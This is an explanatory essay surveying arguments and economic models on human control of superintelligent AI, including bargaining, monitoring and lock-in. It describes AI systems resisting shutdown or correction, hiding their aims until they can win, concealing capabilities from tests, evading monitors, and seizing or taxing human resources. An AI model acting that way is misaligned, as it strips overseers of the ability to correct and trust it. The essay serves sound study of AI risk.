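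Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, found the analogy "quite persuasive". Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 435* that well-meaning employees would find ways to route decisions around their boss so that the company could run at its own speed. They need not want anything that she doesn't want. The second claim assumes that the stronger side has aims it could serve better by taking control, and here the only such aim is to do the job without waiting.

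Unlike the executive in the analogy, who can't freeze her company overnight, someone running an AI can stop it after every step and study its work for as long as they like. But these reviews slow the work down. If the AI takes one minute over a step and the review takes ten, a rival who skips the review works eleven times as fast. Aguirre argues that races between companies, and the savings from delegating work, will push people to give up such checks.

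Shareholders keep some control over companies even though most know little about the business and they meet only once a year. They can do this because auditors, courts and rival firms work at the same speed as the managers. People might use other AI systems to audit the stronger ones, but they would then have to trust the systems doing the auditing.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a similar problem for an AI with authority over people. A legislature can delegate power to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. If an AI understands people far better than they understand it, these safeguards weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee it. Having several safeguards therefore helps less than it seems. If three independent checks each miss a dangerous act one time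 in ten, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they all rely on the same reviewer, who misses it one time in ten, all three still miss it one time in ten.

Aguirre also argues that control is adversarial, with people trying to contain a system that is faster and better at strategy than they are. This argument applies only if the system's goals conflict with theirs. He says people would lose this contest whatever limits they set at the start, but allows that it might be possible in theory to control a superintelligence. Developers would have to increase each system's abilities gradually and prove mathematically that it had the required properties. He thinks this would require almost completely reversing current practice, so his case is more a forecast of how companies will behave than a proof that control is impossible.

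### Does a deal need a balance of power?

People might instead reach an agreement with a stronger AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, argues with Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that such an agreement would not last. Their reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't pursue the goal once someone has turned it off.
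2. People who can turn it off are therefore a threat to its goal.
3. While it might lose a conflict, it does better to make a deal with them or to hide its aims.
4. Once it is nearly certain to win, that reason for restraint disappears.

Bengio and colleagues compare the last stage to the arrival of an invasive species. A predator that wiped out its prey would starve, but an invader that lives the same way as a native species doesn't need that species. They think AI is more like the invader, because developers design it to do the work that people do. They add that nuclear deterrence would no longer keep the peace between two countries if one of them found a reliable way to win.

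Bargaining theory supports a weaker conclusion, since very unequal sides can keep the peace if each side's share roughly matches its power. But the terms may be terrible for the weaker side, since an AI certain to win a conflict with few losses would accept peace only if it got nearly everything.

An AI might also act before it was sure of winning. Bengio and colleagues note that a system that learned its developers were about to replace it could have a reason to move against them at once. The janissaries were in the same position when they heard that Osman II planned to replace them.

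Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by not giving a very capable system goals to pursue in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities. It could also estimate the chance that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. They acknowledge that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and carrying out the answers, so the proposal also depends on people preventing each other from doing this.

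### Goals and laws

LeCun argues that AI systems, however intelligent, will be subservient because people set their goals. He has long argued that clever people don't usually rule, and that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. But Bengio and colleagues argue that even without such a wish, an AI could resist being shut down simply to finish its task.

Setting a goal is also hard, because training rewards behaviour, and different goals may produce the same behaviour during training. In a 2022 study, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end. LeCun agrees that today's language models are not reliably controllable. His argument is about a different design that he hopes will replace them. If that design works, the people who set its goals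 would have an obedient superintelligence, and everyone else would depend on how those people chose to use it.

The economist Robin Hanson would rely less on the machines' goals and more on law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compared living among vastly more capable machines to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. He argued that people could live well on what they owned if the law that kept the peace among the machines also protected people.

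The machines would have some reason to keep such a law, since a machine that helped to rob people might fear that stronger machines would rob it next. But the strong can often limit a law's protection to themselves. In 1832 Georgia held a lottery to give Cherokee land to white citizens, while its courts went on protecting those citizens' property. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west. The settlers did not conclude that their own farms were at risk. Retirees also have votes, and younger people expect to be old one day, whereas no machine expects to become a person.

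Mohseni argues that if people rely on law, their safety depends on whoever enforces it. Once people are too weak to enforce the law themselves, enforcement must come from another AI or from some restraint inside the AI being governed. The law then protects people only if the enforcing AI cares about them or the restraint holds, which is the problem Hanson hoped to avoid.

### What exactly would people lose?

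Hanson's retirees would be comfortable, but they would not be in control. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates several losses that discussions of AI often combine:

- Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. A coach who directs a willing team for its own good has power over the players but doesn't dominate them.
- Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, for example by getting food and shelter or forming friendships.
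- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

If machines made all the major decisions but left people's homes and incomes alone, people would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales argues that powerful AI doesn't automatically bring any of these losses. He says writers usually show only that AI might gain power, and then assume the effect on people. For example, an AI could become very rich without stopping anyone from living well. He concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. He also doubts that AI will seek power without limit, and thinks people will act to reduce the risk.

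Whether powerful AI would disenfranchise people also depends on how it gains its power. If it owned a tenth of the world's companies, people would still control most of the economy. If it also ran the armed forces, people would need its cooperation to enforce any decision it opposed.

### Trade and cheap coexistence

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People don't need much to live well, and a very productive AI could easily provide it. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues from biology and game theory that powerful agents often settle into arrangements other than killing or subjugating one another. But it compares only powerful agents with each other, so its argument may not apply to people and a superintelligence.

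Mohseni agrees with Barnett for an AI with limited goals and people who care only about what they consume. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI. An AI that values its own goal then has a reason to resist, because a correction might stop it from achieving that goal. He calculates how heavily such an AI must weigh human welfare before it accepts correction, and finds that the weight must be higher when people's oversight works better. If correction matters as much to people as consumption, and the AI would otherwise fully achieve its goal, the weight must be at least 0.17 out of 1 when full control would let people correct the AI one time in ten. It must be at least 0.64 when they could correct it nine times in ten.

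In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and enforce contracts, so that they have more to gain from peace. They argue that an AI with no legal standing has little to lose by turning against people, who can shut it down or take whatever it earns. With these rights, it would have a continuing income from trade to protect.

Suppose trade with people is worth 1 a year to an AI, and it values each year at 0.9 of the one before, so that all future trade is worth 10. If seizing everything would bring it 6, it gains more by trading. If it then learns to do most of the work itself and trade falls to 0.5 a year, future trade is worth only 5, and it gains more by seizing everything. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems for this reason, acknowledging that they "may simply not need anything from humans".

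### When would a selfish AI hold back?

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) defends a more optimistic view, even for an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. In its example, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. The AI trades for the zinc as long as people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. The paper then removes people's defences one at a time.

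If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move to a rival's territory. An AI that takes everything loses its workers, so it may do better to take less. If people have nowhere to go, the AI still has an interest in what they will produce next year. It can take everything now and find little later, or take a moderate tax every year. It taxes when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

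where *S* is what it gets from taking everything in the first year, *s* is what it can take each year after that, *T* is the yearly tax, and δ is its discount factor, meaning how much it values next year compared with this year. With *S* = 10, *s* = 1 and *T* = 4, it taxes if δ is at least two thirds. The same condition decides whether an AI with rivals holds back. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient, and warns that designing AI to care only about the near future may therefore backfire.

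People may have some leverage even if the AI has only one chance to take from them. They can produce just enough for themselves, leaving nothing worth stealing, and produce more only if the AI pays in advance. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on west central Africa before colonial rule. Armed traders from the coast could rob villages in the interior, but the villagers kept few goods worth stealing, so the traders gained more by giving them goods on credit and collecting ivory, rubber or wax later.

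Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is impatient. The better outcomes can still be unpleasant. He applies the same reasoning to slavery, where a patient owner would feed and educate enslaved people because they would then produce more. In the terms used for Athens and Melos, the AI would extract from people instead of destroying them. People would not be in charge, because in the case without rivals they have no choices to make.

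The AI might also be able to replace people, a choice that the tax example leaves out. Suppose that for a single payment of 20 it could use their land for machines that would yield 10 a year, starting next year. The table compares the total value of each choice, using the same numbers as before.

| Discount factor | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **11** | 8 | −10 |
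| 0.7 | 12.3 | **13.3** | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 40 | **70** |

With these numbers, an AI keeps people on only if it is moderately patient. A very patient AI pays for the machines because it gives more weight to the many years in which they outproduce people. Patience therefore protects people only while nothing else could use their resources more productively.

### What happens when the AI no longer needs people?

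Mohseni makes this question the centre of his model. People and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The model measures how well people live, and asks whether they can stay better off than they were before AI without relying on the AI to care about them. They can do so only if

*x* < 1 − θ + γ

Here *x* is the share of resources that people need to live as well as before. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it could keep without people. The loss that people can inflict on it in a conflict, γ, is measured as a fraction of the most it could produce.

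The condition comes from comparing what the AI gets with and without a deal. With a deal, people get *x* and help the AI work at full productivity, so it produces 1 − *x*. Without one, the AI has all the resources but works at only a fraction θ of full productivity, and it loses γ in the conflict. It accepts the deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ − γ. The table shows the results when people need a fifth of the resources.

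| AI's independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | AI's output with the deal | AI's output without it | Is a good deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.85 | No |

At an independence of 0.9, the loss people can impose has to exceed 0.1. The "yes" answers also assume that the share needed to keep people working and their institutions running is small enough to meet the same condition, which means below 0.3 in the first row.

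Even then, the condition shows only that a good deal exists. An AI with enough bargaining power may pay people just enough to keep them working, which may leave them worse off than before. Some people would also have more leverage than others. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, each can undercut the others, and the price falls until none gains from the deal. A small group that controlled the only source of advanced chips could do well while most people did badly.

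Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, θ rises and γ falls. People's threats then give them less leverage, because the model measures damage as a share of what the AI can produce. If people can destroy 10 units of output, they threaten a tenth of the output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but only a hundredth if it can produce 1,000.

Economic growth, by contrast, makes a deal easier because it reduces the share of resources people need. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, people need a fifth of the resources if AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, and a twentieth if it has made them twenty times as productive. If they need only a twentieth, a deal that gives people enough is still possible when the AI's independence, θ, is 0.9. But if θ reaches 1 and people can't impose any loss on the AI, an AI that doesn't care about them won't agree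 to even a tiny share, because leaving them anything makes it worse off.

### Where the two models disagree

Both models assume a selfish AI that responds to incentives. The important difference is whether what people produce stays valuable to the AI, because that changes how much each of Thompson's protections is worth.

Competition between AI systems increases the share of resources people get for their help, but only up to what that help is worth. In Mohseni's model, that limit is 1 − θ, where θ is the AI's independence from human help. At an independence of 0.9, people get at most a tenth of the resources, which is half of what they need in the example. Withholding output has the same limit, since a strike by everyone on Earth would reduce that AI's production by a tenth and wouldn't affect a fully independent AI.

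Thompson assumes that human output stays valuable because of comparative advantage, the principle that one can gain by leaving a job to someone who is worse at it. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 10 kilograms of zinc or designs worth 1,000, while a person can make one kilogram of zinc. Making that kilogram itself would take the AI six minutes, in which it could have made designs worth 100. The AI therefore gains by buying the kilogram from the person for anything less than 100.

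But the person also uses land, food and energy. If the resources that support her for that hour could run machines making designs worth 150, the AI would gain more by taking them than by trading with her. Comparative advantage makes trade worthwhile when each side's property is safe, but it doesn't give the stronger side a reason to respect that property. Horses could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but farmers found better uses for the horses' pasture. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who expects well-paid jobs to survive AI, allows for a similar exception, in which more energy always means more computing and starving people to make more AI could be profitable.

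Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing people have. It would have little reason to steal from people, but it might harm them through pollution or other side effects. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, although it is hard to see what they could offer it. Mohseni accepts that an AI which can get everything it wants elsewhere might leave people as well off as before. He doubts that an AI with unlimited goals would, since it could outbid people for land, energy and materials without attacking them.

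Neither author can show how independent AI will become. New kinds of work for people may keep appearing, as they did after earlier waves of automation, in which case θ might never reach 1. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power AI needs still comes from people, as well as how capable AI is.

### How much would the AI have to care?

If leverage disappears, people's position depends on alignment. Mohseni represents it with a number α between 0 and 1, the weight that the AI gives to human welfare, with the remaining 1 − α going to its own goal. Write κ for its capability, the output it gets from one unit of resources, and *b* for people's welfare before AI. If the AI leaves people the share *x*, it gives up κ*x* of its own goal and gains *b* of human welfare. When the AI no longer needs people at all, α must therefore be at least

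κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*)

In his calculations *b* is about 0.63. If people need a fifth of the resources, the AI's α must be at least 0.76 when its capability is 10, 0.97 at 100 and 0.997 at 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units used to measure the AI's goal, so only the trend matters. As the AI finds more valuable uses for resources, it gives up more by leaving some to people, and it has to care almost entirely about people before it will do so.

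The trend depends on the value of extra resources to the AI growing without limit relative to their value to people, a premise Mohseni calls insatiable goals. The premise would be false for an AI that wanted only to cure one disease and had enough resources to do it, because it would lose nothing by leaving people the rest. Fast growth could also make the premise false. If resources became more productive in human hands as quickly as the AI became more capable, *x* would shrink as κ grew, and in the numerical example the required α would stay at 0.76. Mohseni doubts that this could go on for ever, because people need some land, food and energy however good their technology becomes.

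If α is high enough, an AI would leave people well off because it wanted to, but they still wouldn't be in control, just as the baby isn't.

### Could control last?

Even if the first superintelligent systems cared about people, later versions might not. Mohseni considers a population of AI systems in which those that keep more resources make more copies of themselves. Aligned systems leave people a share of their resources and misaligned ones leave nothing, so without punishment the misaligned ones spread faster. Punishment makes them spread more slowly than the aligned ones only if the chance of catching a misaligned system, multiplied by the fraction of its resources it then loses, exceeds the share that aligned systems give away.

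Suppose aligned systems leave people a fifth of their resources. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 60 per cent of their resources, misaligned systems lose 30 per cent on average. That is more than aligned systems give up, so the misaligned ones die out. If monitors catch only 30 per cent, the average loss is 18 per cent and misaligned systems spread. If the monitors are themselves AI systems, any that become misaligned stop doing their job. At the higher catch rate, misaligned systems then take over once they make up more than a third of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, much as a ruler uses separate armed forces to check each other.

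Monitoring is also harder if AI systems conceal what they can do. If people are known to shut down any AI that proves highly capable, even an aligned one may have reason to hide its ability so that it can continue its work. Mohseni shows that under some conditions every highly capable system would do this, and people could then learn nothing about capability from tests. The person deciding whether to shut a system down would be like the ruler who has to choose how large an army to give her general without knowing the size of the outside threat.

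In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest that AI could also make control far more durable than it has ever been. They note that human institutions change because their members die, forget, change their minds and disagree about what the founders meant, whereas AI officials need not do any of these things. An institution could store its instructions in many places, compare the copies regularly and repair any that had changed. It could also restart an official from an earlier version if the official's behaviour drifted.

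Suppose each copy of an instruction has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the institution replaces every copy with the majority version at the end of each year. The yearly chance of losing the original is 1 per cent with one copy, about 0.03 per cent with three, and about one in 80 million with nine. Nine copies would give the instruction about a 99 per cent chance of surviving for a million years. These figures hold only if copies fail independently, and a shared software flaw or a determined attacker could change them all at once.

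Finnveden and his co-authors argue that such an institution could pursue its instructions for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Their argument challenges the assumption that the yearly risk to an arrangement can never fall fast enough for the arrangement to last. But they assume developers have already learned to build AI that faithfully does what its instructions intend, so people would have to solve the alignment problem before these methods could preserve the solution.

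A dictator could use the same methods, so durable control would not necessarily mean that people in general were in control. Even instructions that everyone supported at first might remain in force after people stopped supporting them. If the institution had no procedure for changing them, later generations would live under a power they could not persuade or defeat.
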